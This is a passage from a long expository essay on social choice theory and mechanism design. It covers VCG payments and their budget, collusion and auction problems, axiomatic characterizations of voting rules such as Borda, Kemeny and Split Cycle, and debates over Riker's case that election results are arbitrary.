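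One solution is to give the money to someone whose values don't count. If that person is Cy, only Ann's and Ben's values count, and the bridge wins with 60. Ann pays 40, because Ben alone would have chosen the park, and Cy receives the 40. The budget balances, but the group gets an option worth 60 in total instead of 80. In this example, that is no better than choosing the library and throwing away 20.

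Nath and Sandholm (2016), in *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains*, call such a person a *sink*. They proved that every strategyproof mechanism that balances the budget, treats all options equally and does not use chance has at least one sink, even if everyone's values lie within a known range. Ignoring one person matters less in a large group. With the best such mechanism, the worst-case loss per person shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people. In two applications with real data, the loss under a simple randomized version was 5 to 100 times smaller than the worst case.

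Another solution is to require less than strategyproofness. If everyone knows how likely different values are, a mechanism can charge each person the *average* loss that their report would cause others. That charge doesn't depend on what the others report, so the mechanism can pay it to the others without affecting their incentives. Arrow, and independently Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, published mechanisms of this kind in 1979 that choose efficiently and balance the budget. But honesty is then best only on average, and only if others are honest too. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) adds that some people may expect to do better by not taking part.

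Voluntary participation makes the budget problem worse. If nobody may end up worse off than under the status quo, every efficient and strategyproof mechanism will sometimes need an outside subsidy. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, asks how much the organizer would need to know to escape this. If two neighbours are negotiating over a boundary, the organizer can avoid a subsidy by knowing only that their largest possible joint gain is either zero or between, say, $50,000 and $100,000. With ten people, the range narrows to between $90,000 and $100,000. To avoid a surplus as well, the organizer must know the exact gain. Nakamura proves that less precise information would not be enough for either goal.

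When the leftover money goes to outsiders and is lost to the group, it may be better to avoid payments altogether. Gershkov and colleagues cite a result that, for choices between two options, a planner who counts that loss does best with a mechanism without payments.

### Only weighted sums

VCG maximizes total value, but a group might prefer some other aim, such as protecting the person who gains least. In 1979 the economist Kevin Roberts determined which rules *any* system of payments can make strategyproof. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, give an exact statement. Suppose there are at least three options, each of them can win, and people's values can be any numbers. Then the rule must choose the option x that maximizes

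w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x) + c(x)

Here vᵢ(x) is person i's value for option x, wᵢ is a fixed non-negative weight, and c(x) is a fixed bonus for x. At least one weight must be positive. If Ann's values count double in the earlier example, the bridge wins with 120 to the library's 100. A council could also favour the park by giving it a bonus of 40, raising its total from 50 to 90.

Another rule chooses the option whose lowest individual value is highest. Here it chooses the library, whose lowest value is 20, compared with zero for the other two options. Suppose Ann subtracts 30 from all her values and reports 30, −30 and −10. The lowest values are now 0 for the bridge, −30 for the park and −10 for the library, so the bridge wins. Payments can't prevent this kind of lie. Subtracting the same amount from every option doesn't change which is the best buy, so someone whose values really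 were 30, −30 and −10 would choose the same option as Ann from any price list, except perhaps when two options tied. But the rule has to choose the library when Ann's values are the true ones and the bridge when this other person's are.

Any strategyproof rule must therefore ignore levels of value and use only differences. In Sen's framework, the same condition, together with Arrow's other conditions and equal treatment of people, led to the sum of utilities. Mishra and Sen show that a strategyproof rule that treats all options equally implies a ranking that satisfies weak Pareto and compares two options using only people's values for those two. The second property is a counterpart of IIA, and it follows from strategyproofness, as strong monotonicity did in voting.

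Roberts's theorem thus resembles Arrow's, but its conclusion is much less bleak. When a rule can use only rankings, similar conditions leave only dictatorship. With money, dictatorship is the extreme case in which every weight except one is zero. The group can give everyone equal weight, but it still can't give priority to the worst off as leximin does.

The theorem has exceptions. With two options and no payments, majority voting is strategyproof but doesn't maximize any weighted sum. Other rules become possible when values lie within limits. Mishra and Sen describe one for two people and three options with values between 0 and 1, but they prove that such limits don't allow other rules if the rule must treat all options equally.

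### Rich and poor

VCG counts a dollar equally whoever offers it. Suppose Ann becomes so rich that money matters only a tenth as much to her as before. She would then pay 600 for the bridge and 200 for the library, so the bridge beats the library by 600 to 260. The group's choice has changed, even though she enjoys neither project more than before. She pays 60, but the money can't simply go to Ben and Cy as compensation, because they might then misreport their values to increase it.

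Honesty is still Ann's best policy here, since a dollar is worth the same to her in every outcome. But the mechanism maximizes willingness to pay, which may differ from well-being. Under Roberts's theorem, the group could count each of Ann's dollars as ten cents, provided it did not base this weight on her own report. To choose the weight, though, the group would need the kind of comparison between people that Robbins thought science could not make.

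Payments may not prevent dictatorship if the value of money to a person changes with how much they already have to pay. Ann might pay 40 more for the bridge than for the library when the library is free, but only 20 more if the library already costs her 50. Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018), in *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, found that even slight departures from quasilinear utility can bring dictatorship back. Suppose people may have any quasilinear preferences or one additional type of preference in which, as with Ann, the extra amount a person would pay for one option over another varies with the price. Then any strategyproof mechanism that does not use chance, allows every option to win, never pays people and never leaves anyone worse off than with their least favourite option for free must have a dictator, who chooses from a fixed price list.

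Like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this result counts any gain from lying, however small. If payments are small compared with people's incomes, quasilinear utility may be a good approximation and the gains from lying under VCG may be slight. The approximation is much less convincing when someone could lose their house because of the decision.

### Collusion and low revenue

VCG protects against lies by one person, but not against lies that several people agree on. In *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (1979), Green and Laffont give an example in which one person values a project at −3 and two others value it at 1 each. If everyone is honest, the project fails. If the two supporters both report 3, it goes ahead and neither pays anything, because removing either one's report would not make the total negative. The plan is risky because if the opponent's value turns out to be −5, each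 supporter has to pay 2 for a project worth 1 to them.

Green and Laffont proved that no efficient and strategyproof mechanism can prevent this for coalitions of any given size, from two people upwards. They also found that, in large groups, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the population is very unlikely to gain much per member. Their model assumes that a coalition has to guess what others will report.

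VCG can fail more badly in auctions. Ausubel and Milgrom imagine a government selling two radio spectrum licences. Bidder 1 would pay up to $2 billion for the pair but nothing for a single licence. Bidders 2 and 3 would each pay up to $2 billion for one licence. VCG gives each of them a licence and charges them nothing. The other bidders get $2 billion of value whether or not bidder 2 takes part, so bidder 2 pays nothing, and the same applies to bidder 3. If bidder 3 withdrew, the government's revenue would rise from zero to $2 billion.

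This also gives losing bidders a way to cheat. If bidders 2 and 3 each value a licence at only $0.5 billion, bidder 1 should win. But if they both bid $2 billion, they win the licences for free. A single company could do the same by bidding under two names.

Ausubel and Milgrom show that these problems disappear if all bidders treat the items as substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of one item never makes them want less of another. For example, if bidder 1 would pay $1 billion for either licence alone, the original auction raises $2 billion. Even one bidder who needs a complete package can bring the problems back.

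Limited budgets cause problems for VCG even without collusion. Suppose bidder A values each of two licences at $1 billion but can't bid more than $1.2 billion in total. Bidder B offers $800 million for one licence. If a third bidder, C, offers nothing, A does best by bidding less than $400 million for a single licence, so that its $1.2 billion bid for the pair wins. If C offers $1.1 billion for one licence, A needs to bid more than $800 million for a single licence to win anything. A therefore has to guess what C will do, which VCG was supposed to make unnecessary.

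### Where VCG has been used

Ausubel and Milgrom call practical applications of Vickrey's design "rare at best". They don't think complexity fully explains this, since governments and companies have used other complicated auctions, for example to buy school milk in Chile and bus services in London. Rothkopf (2007), in *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical*, goes further and argues that research that preserves honesty as a dominant strategy while compromising on the mechanism's other problems has limited practical value.

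Online advertising is the main exception. Varian and Harris (2014), in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, write that Facebook was using VCG to sell advertisements. Google considered VCG for search advertising in 2002 but kept its existing auction, in which advertisers pay prices based on the next-highest bid. It did so because its engineers were busy, VCG was harder to explain, and advertisers would have had to bid more than they were used to.

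In late 2012 Google introduced a modified version of VCG for advertisements on other websites. Sometimes one large advertisement attracts more clicks than four small ones, and VCG made it easier to decide when to show the large one and what to charge for it. Advertisers didn't need to know the layout in advance, since they only had to report what a click was worth to them.

Some governments have sold spectrum through the *combinatorial clock auction*, which adapts Vickrey's idea to bidding over several rounds. Levin and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, found that bidders in this auction may act strategically in many ways, such as asking for more than they want, asking for less, or bidding to harm their rivals.

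These are all sales, and in a sale the leftover money is the seller's revenue. A town choosing between a bridge and a library has no seller to take the money, which may help explain why VCG has found more use in auctions than in public decisions. Often payments are not allowed at all. Schummer and Vohra cite organ donation, where paying donors is illegal, and many political decisions.

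## Which axioms single out a particular voting rule?

A group that can't use payments and won't leave its decisions to chance still has to choose a voting rule. With three or more options, every rule fails at least one of Arrow's conditions, and under nearly every rule a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. The group can decide which properties matter most to it and look for a rule that has them. A *characterization* is a theorem that only one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a given list of axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such theorems as the typical result in the field today.

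Many of these lists are uncomfortably similar to Arrow's, and in his 1998 Nobel lecture Sen explained why they have to be. If several rules meet a set of axioms, we need more axioms to choose between them, so we add axioms until one rule is left. Adding any axiom which that rule fails then leaves no rule at all. Sen compared this to "brinkmanship". In his view, what matters is whether the axioms are reasonable, and a nearby impossibility theorem doesn't show that anything is wrong with social choice theory.

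### Majority rule for two options

The mathematician Kenneth May published an early characterization in 1952 for votes between two options, x and y. Besides an unrestricted domain, it has three conditions. *Anonymity* means that the result stays the same if two voters exchange ballots. *Neutrality* means that if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. *Positive responsiveness* means that a voter's switch from y to x never hurts x and turns a tie into a win for x.

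Majority rule is the only rule that meets all four. By anonymity, only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose ten people split five to five between x and y. If they all switched sides, neutrality would require the result to reverse, but the totals would be the same, so the result would also have to stay the same. It must therefore be a tie. If one person then moves from y to x, positive responsiveness makes x the winner at six to four, and x must keep winning as more people join. A similar argument covers odd numbers of voters.

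By May's theorem, any rule for two options other than majority rule violates anonymity, neutrality or positive responsiveness. Dictatorship and unequal voting weights violate anonymity. Requiring two thirds of the votes to replace the status quo violates neutrality, but favoring the status quo may be reasonable, as when a jury presumes that a defendant is innocent. If neither option can win without two thirds, the rule violates positive responsiveness, because one more vote may not be enough to break a tie.

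Sen's point applies even to majority rule. If we drop neutrality, many supermajority rules qualify alongside it. If we keep all four conditions and also forbid ties, no rule qualifies when the number of voters is even.

### One election with three winners

With more options, sensible rules can disagree even when majorities don't form a cycle. Suppose 19 people vote as follows:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
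|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | A | C |
| 4 | B | C | A |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A wins under plurality voting, with seven first places against six each for B and C. Borda's system gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so B wins with 21 points to C's 20 and A's 16. C is the Condorcet winner, because it beats both A and B head to head by ten votes to nine.

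The case for A depends on counting only first choices. Robert Goodin and Christian List showed in 2006 that conditions like May's lead to plurality voting when each ballot names a single option. When voters provide full rankings, ignoring the rest of the ballot is harder to justify.

One objection to A is that its lead comes entirely from voters who arguably cancel each other out. Three voters rank A, B, C and six rank C, B, A, so we can remove three pairs with exactly opposite views. We can also remove the four who rank A, C, B along with the four who rank B, C, A. This leaves two voters with B, A, C and three with C, B, A, none of whom puts A first.

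*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) adopts the condition behind this argument, *neutral reversal*, under which adding two voters with opposite rankings must not change the result. Plurality violates it because each such pair gives one point each to two of the three options and none to the third. Borda's system satisfies it, and so do Condorcet methods that use only the margins of head-to-head votes. Neutral reversal therefore counts against A but doesn't settle the choice between B and C.

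### What follows from merging groups

The choice between B and C depends largely on what should happen when groups merge. Maximal lotteries satisfy population-consistency, and the counterpart of this condition for ordinary voting is that if two separate groups have any winners in common, those should be the winners of the merged group.

In the 1970s John Smith and Peyton Young showed that only *scoring rules* satisfy this condition together with anonymity and neutrality. A scoring rule gives points for each position on a ballot and elects the option with the highest total, sometimes using a second set of points to break ties. Plurality and Borda are both scoring rules.

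The proof is geometric. By anonymity, we can describe an electorate by how many voters hold each ranking. For three options this takes six numbers, which form a point in six-dimensional space. Merging two groups adds their numbers. If A wins in both groups, it wins in any mixture of them, so the points where A wins form a region without dents or holes, and the same is true for B. A flat boundary can separate two such regions, so we can compare A and B by giving each ranking a fixed weight and adding the weights of all the ballots. By neutrality, we can replace these weights with points for each position in a ranking.

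No sensible scoring rule elects C in the 19-voter election. Suppose a first place earns one point, a second place earns s points, where s is between 0 and 1, and a last place earns nothing. A gets 7 + 2s, B gets 6 + 9s and C gets 6 + 8s. A wins if s is below 1/7, and B wins if s is above 1/7.

In 1974 Young singled out Borda's system with two further conditions. *Cancellation* requires all the options to tie if every head-to-head vote is a tie. *Faithfulness* requires a group with one member to elect that member's favourite. An example with three options shows why cancellation leads to Borda. If one voter ranks A, B, C and another ranks C, B, A, every head-to-head vote is a tie, so all three options must get the same total. A and C each have a first place and a last place, while B has two second places, so a second place must be worth exactly halfway between a first and a last. Faithfulness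 ensures that higher places get more points.

Holliday and Pacuit point out that Borda's ranking is the same as ranking options by the sum of their head-to-head margins over all the others. In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, Nitzan and Rubinstein use conditions similar to Young's but don't require each voter's preferences to be transitive.

These conditions favour B over C. After the opposite ballots cancel, three voters rank C, B, A and two rank B, A, C. Suppose we add six more people, two with each of the rankings in Condorcet's cycle (A, B, C; B, C, A; C, A, B). By symmetry, these six are tied among all three options, so adding them shouldn't change the result. Removing pairs with opposite rankings again leaves one voter with C, B, A and two with B, C, A. All three rank A last and two of them prefer B to C, so B should win. B should therefore also win among the original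 five, although three of them rank C first.

A defender of Condorcet can reply that the six newcomers prefer B to C by four to two, so it would be no surprise if they changed a close vote between those options. This is a good reply, but it means rejecting the merging condition.

### Merging whole rankings

The earlier nine-voter example of this conflict assumed that a Condorcet cycle produces a three-way tie. *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (Young and Levenglick, 1977) proves the conflict without this assumption. Suppose that when two voters hold each of Condorcet's rankings, a rule breaks the tie in favour of A. In a separate group, two people rank A, C, B and one ranks C, A, B, so the rule elects A, the Condorcet winner. But when the groups are combined, C beats both A and B by five votes to four. We can find a similar group whichever option the rule picks, so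 no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner satisfies the merging condition.

Young and Levenglick found that the conflict disappears if we apply the merging condition to whole rankings. If two groups would each choose the same ranking, they must also choose it together. Their main conditions besides this one are neutrality and a rule that a ranking must never place y immediately above x if a majority prefers x. If x and y tie, they can be swapped. The only voting rule that meets these conditions is one that the mathematician John Kemeny had proposed.

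*Kemeny's rule* chooses the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots, counting one disagreement each time a voter orders a pair of options the other way. In the 19-voter election, the ranking C, B, A has 25 disagreements, one fewer than B, C, A, so C comes first. Kemeny also considered minimizing the sum of squared distances from the ballots, and left the choice between the two methods open. Young and Levenglick prefer the simple count because minimizing squared distances can fail to put a Condorcet winner first.

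The proof for three options works by splitting up the majority margins. Suppose A beats B by 10, B beats C by 30 and C beats A by 20, as in the earlier example of a maximal lottery. We can split these margins into three parts:

- A cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 10. Neutrality and the merging condition require the rule to allow A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B.
- An extra margin of 20 for B over C, which allows every ranking with B above C.
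- An extra margin of 10 for C over A, which allows every ranking with C above A.

Only the ranking B, C, A appears in all three parts, so the merging condition requires the group to choose it. The maximal lottery for these margins gives A the highest probability, but Kemeny's rule puts A last. For more than three options, Young and Levenglick use a geometric argument like the one for scoring rules.

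Kemeny's rule avoids the conflict because the merging condition for whole rankings applies only when the groups share a ranking, and sharing a winner isn't enough. In the nine-voter case, the group of three would choose A, C, B. That isn't one of the rankings tied for the group of six, so the condition doesn't require A to stay first when the groups merge. People who wanted the merging condition because they cared about winners may not find this very satisfying.

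### Can position show how much people care?

In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin (2024) derives Borda's rule by relaxing Arrow's IIA. His *modified IIA* requires the group to rank x and y the same way in two profiles only if every voter ranks them the same way in both and has the same number of options between them. Holliday and Pacuit note that Donald Saari had proposed this condition in the 1990s.

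Maskin argues that the number of options a voter ranks between x and y is evidence of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Suppose a voter's first, second and third choices have utilities of 10, 6 and 0. If z is ranked between x and y, the difference in utility between x and y is 10. If z is ranked above both, the difference is 6, and if z is ranked below both, it is 4. Whatever the three utilities are, the expected difference is larger when z is in between.

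For example, suppose 45% of voters rank x, z, y and 55% rank y, x, z. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, x beats y by 245 points to 210 per hundred voters. If the 45% rank x, y, z instead, y wins by 255 to 245. IIA forbids this reversal, but modified IIA allows it because z is no longer between x and y in the 45%'s rankings.

For a continuous electorate, in which we count shares of voters instead of individuals, Maskin proves that Borda is the only rule that meets modified IIA and several milder conditions. These are unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, continuity and a merging condition weak enough that even instant runoff satisfies it. The merging condition applies only when all the groups have the same strict ranking of the options, and it requires only that their top option stay on top.

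A special case shows the idea of the proof. Suppose voters hold only the rankings x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. If a third of them hold each, symmetry requires a tie between x and y. Voters with x, y, z and voters with z, x, y both place x directly above y, so by modified IIA it doesn't matter how voters are split between these two rankings. The tie therefore holds whenever exactly a third of voters rank y, z, x. By positive responsiveness, x beats y if fewer do, and y beats x if more do. So one voter who puts y two places above x balances two who put x one place above y, as in Borda's system.

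For other profiles, Maskin splits the electorate into symmetrical groups and merges them. He credits Gabriel Gendler with a three-option rule that meets every condition except the merging one. Gendler's *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) examines such alternatives. Barokas and Nitzan's *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (2025) extends Maskin's result to finite numbers of voters by replacing continuity with a condition that limits how much small changes in voters' preferences can affect the result.

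Maskin's argument about intensity seems sound for honest voters when we know nothing else about the options, but we often know more. If z is nearly a copy of y, its position between x and y is weak evidence of how strongly a voter prefers x to y. Voters who know that position counts can also move a rival down their ballots, as the earlier Borda example showed.

### The case for majorities

Maskin also argues that modified IIA prevents vote splitting. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters instead ranked Kasich, Trump, Rubio, Kasich would win. No voter reverses Kasich and Trump or ever ranks Rubio between them, so modified IIA requires the group to rank those two the same way in both cases. Plurality doesn't, so it violates modified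 IIA.

Holliday and Pacuit object that Borda still has spoilers. In the earlier five-voter election, adding C changed the winner from A to B, even though everyone preferred B to C. In Maskin's framework, however, an option is a spoiler only if it changes the result by moving from the bottom of every ballot to the top of some. C only reaches second place, so it isn't a spoiler by that definition.

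Holliday and Pacuit have another objection to IIA. Suppose Condorcet's second voter ranks B, A, C instead of B, C, A. Majorities then prefer A to both B and C, so it seems right that A defeats B. If the voter now swaps A and C, the cycle returns. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, so IIA requires A to defeat B again. But the three options are now in symmetrical positions, so B would also have to defeat C, and C would have to defeat A, leaving nobody to elect. Holliday and Pacuit conclude that a majority preference for one option over another can be enough for a defeat in one election but not in a less coherent one. With four candidates, they can make the same objection to modified IIA.

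Their replacement is *coherent IIA*. If x defeats y, x must still defeat y when we remove other options or reduce the other majority margins, provided each voter ranks x and y as before. Such changes can weaken or remove cycles but can't create them. The other axioms are neutral reversal, anonymity, neutrality, and the requirements that at least one option is always undefeated, that doubling every ballot doesn't cancel a defeat, and that extra support never hurts an option in a two-way race.

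Split Cycle, which drops the weakest majority victories from each cycle, meets all these conditions. It is also the most decisive rule that does, since any defeat under another such rule is also a defeat under Split Cycle. To see why, suppose x defeats y under another such rule, although x's win over y is the weakest in some cycle. By coherent IIA, x must still defeat y after we remove all options outside the cycle and reduce every other win in it to the margin of x's win over y. The wins in the cycle are then all alike, so each option must defeat the next, and none is undefeated.

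This theorem allows other rules, even one under which no option ever defeats another. Split Cycle can also leave several options undefeated, as it does with Condorcet's three voters, so it needs a way to break ties. In the cycle with margins of 10, 30 and 20, it drops A's win over B and elects B. B then defeats C and C defeats A, but B does not defeat A, so the defeats don't form a ranking. Split Cycle gives up both social ordering and IIA. Holliday and Pacuit show that giving up only one of them would not be enough to escape results like Arrow's.

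In return, Split Cycle better protects majorities from spoilers. In the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, Andy Montroll would have beaten every other candidate head to head, but Bob Kiss won under instant runoff. Montroll would have won if a third candidate, Kurt Wright, had not run. Under Split Cycle, an option that would be undefeated without a newcomer stays undefeated when the newcomer enters, as long as a majority prefers it to the newcomer.

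### When voting makes things worse

Under a scoring rule, voting honestly never gets you a worse result than staying home. Your ballot gives the options you prefer at least as many points as the ones you like less, so it can't replace the winner with one you like less. But Moulin proved in 1988 that if there are at least four options and enough voters, any rule that always picks a single winner, and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, will sometimes give a voter a better result for staying home.

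To see why, suppose a rule elects every Condorcet winner and never gives voters a better result for staying home. If D wins and more people who rank D first turn up, D must still win, or the new voters would have done better by staying home. Now suppose A beats D by 5 votes and A's worst defeat is by 3. If four more people turn up and rank D first and A second, A still beats D by 1 and beats every other option too. The rule must then elect A, so it couldn't have elected D before they voted. In general, an option can't win if a rival beats it by more than the rival's own worst defeat.

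Consider 15 voters:

- 3 rank A, D, B, C.
- 3 rank A, D, C, B.
- 5 rank D, B, C, A.
- 4 rank B, C, A, D.

A beats D by 5, D beats both B and C by 7, B beats C by 9, and both B and C beat A by 3. A's worst defeat is by 3, so its win over D rules out D. D's worst defeat is by 5, so its wins over B and C rule them out. The rule must elect A.

Four more people now turn up and rank C, A, B, D. If B or D wins, they would have done better by staying home, so the winner must be A or C. C now beats A by 7, and C's worst defeat is by 5, which rules out A. B beats C by 5, and B's worst defeat is by 3, which rules out C. So no rule can meet both requirements.

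Split Cycle elects A from the first 15 voters and B from all 19, so the four added voters get their third choice instead of their second. Holliday and Pacuit note that Split Cycle still avoids a stronger version of this paradox, in which adding voters who rank the winner first makes it lose.

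## Do the theorems show that collective judgments are arbitrary?

In the 19-voter election, A won under plurality voting, B under Borda's system and C under any rule that elects the Condorcet winner. The American political scientist William Riker concluded from cases like this, in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), that elections can't reveal the will of the people because no such will exists. Economists had already become gloomy about welfare economics, the study of which policies and economic arrangements are best for people. Sen quotes William Baumol's 1965 remark that statements about its significance had "an ill-concealed resemblance to obituary notices".

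### Riker's two premises

The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless* gives Riker's definition of populism. It is the view that the will of the people ought to be government policy, and that people are free when their wishes are law. Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, finds two main premises in Riker's case against it:

- Reasonable voting rules can choose different winners from the same preferences, and Arrow's theorem leaves no rule with a claim to be the correct one.
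- Every rule is open to manipulation, so even a group that has settled on a rule can't tell whether honest votes would have given the same result.

Riker concluded that election results are "arbitrary". He meant that nobody can assume they reflect what voters really want, not that they are random.

Dowding illustrates both premises with a university reception that can serve only one drink. Of the six drinks on the list, five guests from the business school rank beer first and coffee second, while four teetotal theologians rank coffee first and beer last. A majority prefers beer to coffee, but coffee wins under Borda. The organizer, who wants alcohol served, then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business guests rank these just below beer, and the theologians rank them below everything else. Beer now wins under Borda by 61 points to 56. If the theologians realize what the organizer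 is doing, they can falsely rank beer below the added drinks, and coffee wins again, even though nobody's tastes have changed.

The first premise is true as a claim about what *can* happen. But Arrow's theorem concerns how a rule behaves across all profiles, and in many single profiles the same option wins under every common rule. Mackie (2003), whose book *Democracy Defended* is a long reply to Riker, thinks such agreement is normal. In *Is Democracy Impossible?*, he argues that real people's rankings are at least mildly correlated, and that reasonable rules then tend to agree. The rarity of cycles in real elections only partly supports him, because rules can disagree even without a cycle, as they did in the 19-voter election.

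The second premise is weaker. Mackie points out that if we sometimes can't rule out manipulation, it doesn't follow that we never can. Riker's historical examples also undermine his claim that votes hide preferences. A politician who manipulates an agenda must have a good idea of what the voters want, and so must a historian who claims to have detected the manipulation. Critics say that Riker and his followers found only about a dozen examples in nearly 3,000 years of politics. Mackie argues that in each one the manipulation didn't happen or the evidence for it is very weak. Dowding considers this Mackie's strongest argument, though it doesn't deal with ordinary strategic voting, which can happen without a politician manipulating the vote.

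### The election of 1860

One of Riker's main examples is the election that made Abraham Lincoln president. Texas Politics gives the results:

| Candidate | Party | Popular vote | Electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln | Republican | 39.8% | 180 |
| Douglas | Democratic | 29.5% | 12 |
| Breckinridge | Southern Democratic | 18.1% | 72 |
| Bell | Constitutional Union | 12.6% | 39 |

Riker believed that Democratic leaders had kept slavery out of national politics since 1820, and that their northern opponents revived the issue to split the Democrats. He estimated how voters would have ranked all four candidates. As Mackie describes in the chapter *Unmanipulating the manipulation*, these estimates produced a cycle among the top three candidates, and different voting rules gave different winners.

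Mackie disputes both the history and the cycle. In *Antebellum politics concluded*, he finds that Stephen Douglas wins head-to-head votes, the Borda count, a runoff, a vote in which each voter may approve two candidates, and a vote won by the candidate with the fewest last places. Tabarrok and Spector also reconstructed the voters' rankings in *Would the Borda Count Have Avoided the Civil War?*, and Ratliff (2016) reproduces them in *1860 Presidential Election*. On Tabarrok and Spector's figures, Douglas beats both Lincoln and John Bell by about 58% to 42%, and John Breckinridge by 79% to 21%. Even on Riker's figures, which WhyDoMath's *Procedures & Applications* uses, Douglas beats Lincoln by about 54% to 46%.

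Lincoln, Douglas and Bell therefore form a cycle only if Bell beats Douglas and loses to Lincoln. In Tabarrok and Spector's reconstruction, just over half of Lincoln's supporters preferred Douglas to Bell. If only a third had done so, Bell would have beaten Douglas. But Bell also beats Lincoln in the reconstruction, by 52% to 48%, so Bell would then have been the Condorcet winner. A cycle would also require a shift from Bell to Lincoln. The ballots didn't record second choices, so we can't exclude a cycle, but only rather particular guesses about those choices produce one.

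Riker seems right that the voting rule mattered. Lincoln won although a majority probably preferred Douglas to him, and Douglas came last in the electoral college. But in that case a fairly clear majority preference existed, and the rule failed to follow it.

Riker still supported elections, because they let voters remove bad officials. Mackie objects that if results are arbitrary, officials have little reason to behave well. Dowding replies that bad officials only need to be more likely to lose than good ones. This answers the objection, but it also implies that results carry some information about what voters think. Riker's argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that when preferences are closely divided or reasonable rules would produce different winners, the winner can't claim to be the people's choice in any sense independent of the rule.

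### Is one profile enough?

Arrow wrote in 1950 that because of his theorem "we cannot construct a Bergson social welfare function", the function that Bergson and Samuelson had proposed for judging whole states of the economy. Little and Samuelson answered that a society needs a ranking only for the preferences its members have. Samuelson wrote in 1967 of the profile that Bergson needed: "It could be any one, but it is only one." With only one profile, IIA requires nothing, so Arrow's proof doesn't apply.

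Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, reconstruct the debate that followed. In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, published impossibility theorems that need only one profile. They replaced IIA with neutrality within that profile, so society must treat two pairs of options alike if everyone's preferences over them match. They also assumed that every possible pattern of preferences over three options occurs somewhere among the options. Together with weak Pareto, these conditions imply that society's ranking follows one person's strict preferences on every pair. That person need not be a dictator in Arrow's sense, because the ranking might follow somebody else if preferences changed.

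The main step is short for two people. Suppose Ann prefers both c and d to x, Ben prefers x to both, and they agree that d is better than c. By neutrality, society must rank c against x as it ranks d against x. It can't rank both pairs as tied, because c and d would then tie too, which would violate weak Pareto. So it ranks both options above x, as Ann does, or both below x, as Ben does. By neutrality again, society follows the same person's preference whenever the two disagree.

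Samuelson thought this was too easy, because neutrality almost assumes the conclusion. He imagined dividing 100 chocolates between two people. Suppose person 1 has all of them, and we think it would be better to give one to person 2. Person 1 opposes this transfer and person 2 favours it. Each would take the same side on a transfer of all 100, so by neutrality we must approve that as well. This is a convincing objection to neutrality whenever we are deciding how to distribute goods.

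Fleurbaey and Mongin also discuss an example from the economist David Mayston. Ann ranks four options x, z, w, y, and Ben ranks them w, y, x, z. Suppose society considers x and y equally good. Both people prefer w to y and x to z, so society must rank w above z. But neutrality would require w and z to tie, since Ann and Ben disagree about them just as they disagree about x and y. In Ann's ranking, z and w lie between x and y, while in Ben's, x and y lie between w and z. We can therefore tell from their rankings alone that the choice between w and z matters less to Ann, and more to Ben, than the choice between x and y.

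### Did Samuelson win?

Parks thought that Bergson and Samuelson were committed to neutrality because they used only people's rankings and made no comparisons of utility. He didn't claim that neutrality was reasonable. Kemp and Ng took the same position in 1977, writing that their condition "gives expression to the requirement that only individual orderings count".

The mistake concerns the units of utility. As an earlier example showed, measuring one person's utility in smaller units can reverse a ranking based on the total. Bergson and Samuelson would change the formula along with the units, giving each smaller unit less weight so that the ranking stays the same. Parks kept the formula fixed and required the ranking to stay the same whenever the units changed, which leads to neutrality. In 1982 Kemp and Ng published what they called the missing proof that neutrality follows from Samuelson's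 assumptions, but they had to add an independence condition that isn't among those assumptions.

The smallest-fraction rule for dividing fruit, described earlier, is a counterexample. It uses only people's rankings, satisfies weak Pareto and favours nobody, but it isn't neutral. Samuelson sketched a similar function in 1977, though Fleurbaey and Mongin complain that he explained it badly.

They also think Samuelson chose the wrong defence, since the real dispute was over IIA, not the number of profiles. But in 1967 he still found Arrow's conditions reasonable. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, suggests that IIA appealed to Samuelson because he considered any information about utility beyond a person's ranking meaningless. He did not write until 1987 that he and Bergson were "explicitly (and reasonably)" violating IIA. Arrow had also retreated by then, writing in 1983 that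 rumours that his theorem had made Bergson's function impossible were "quite confused".

Parks, Kemp and Ng showed that considering a single profile does not avoid the impossibility for anyone who accepts neutrality. Samuelson's side showed that welfare economists can reject neutrality and still use only rankings. But this success was limited, because Bergson and Samuelson never said which function a society should use. Fleurbaey and Mongin call the Bergson–Samuelson function useless for policy until somebody adds a principle of fairness, such as the one behind the fruit rule.

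### Judging the results of voting

Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, wants to judge voting rules by the utility of their results, whereas theorists usually compare the conditions that rules meet when everyone votes honestly. Lehtinen argues that strategic voters can make any rule violate any condition that separates one common rule from another. For example, majority voting satisfies IIA when votes are honest, but in a series of majority votes, people may vote between x and y according to how each would do against z.

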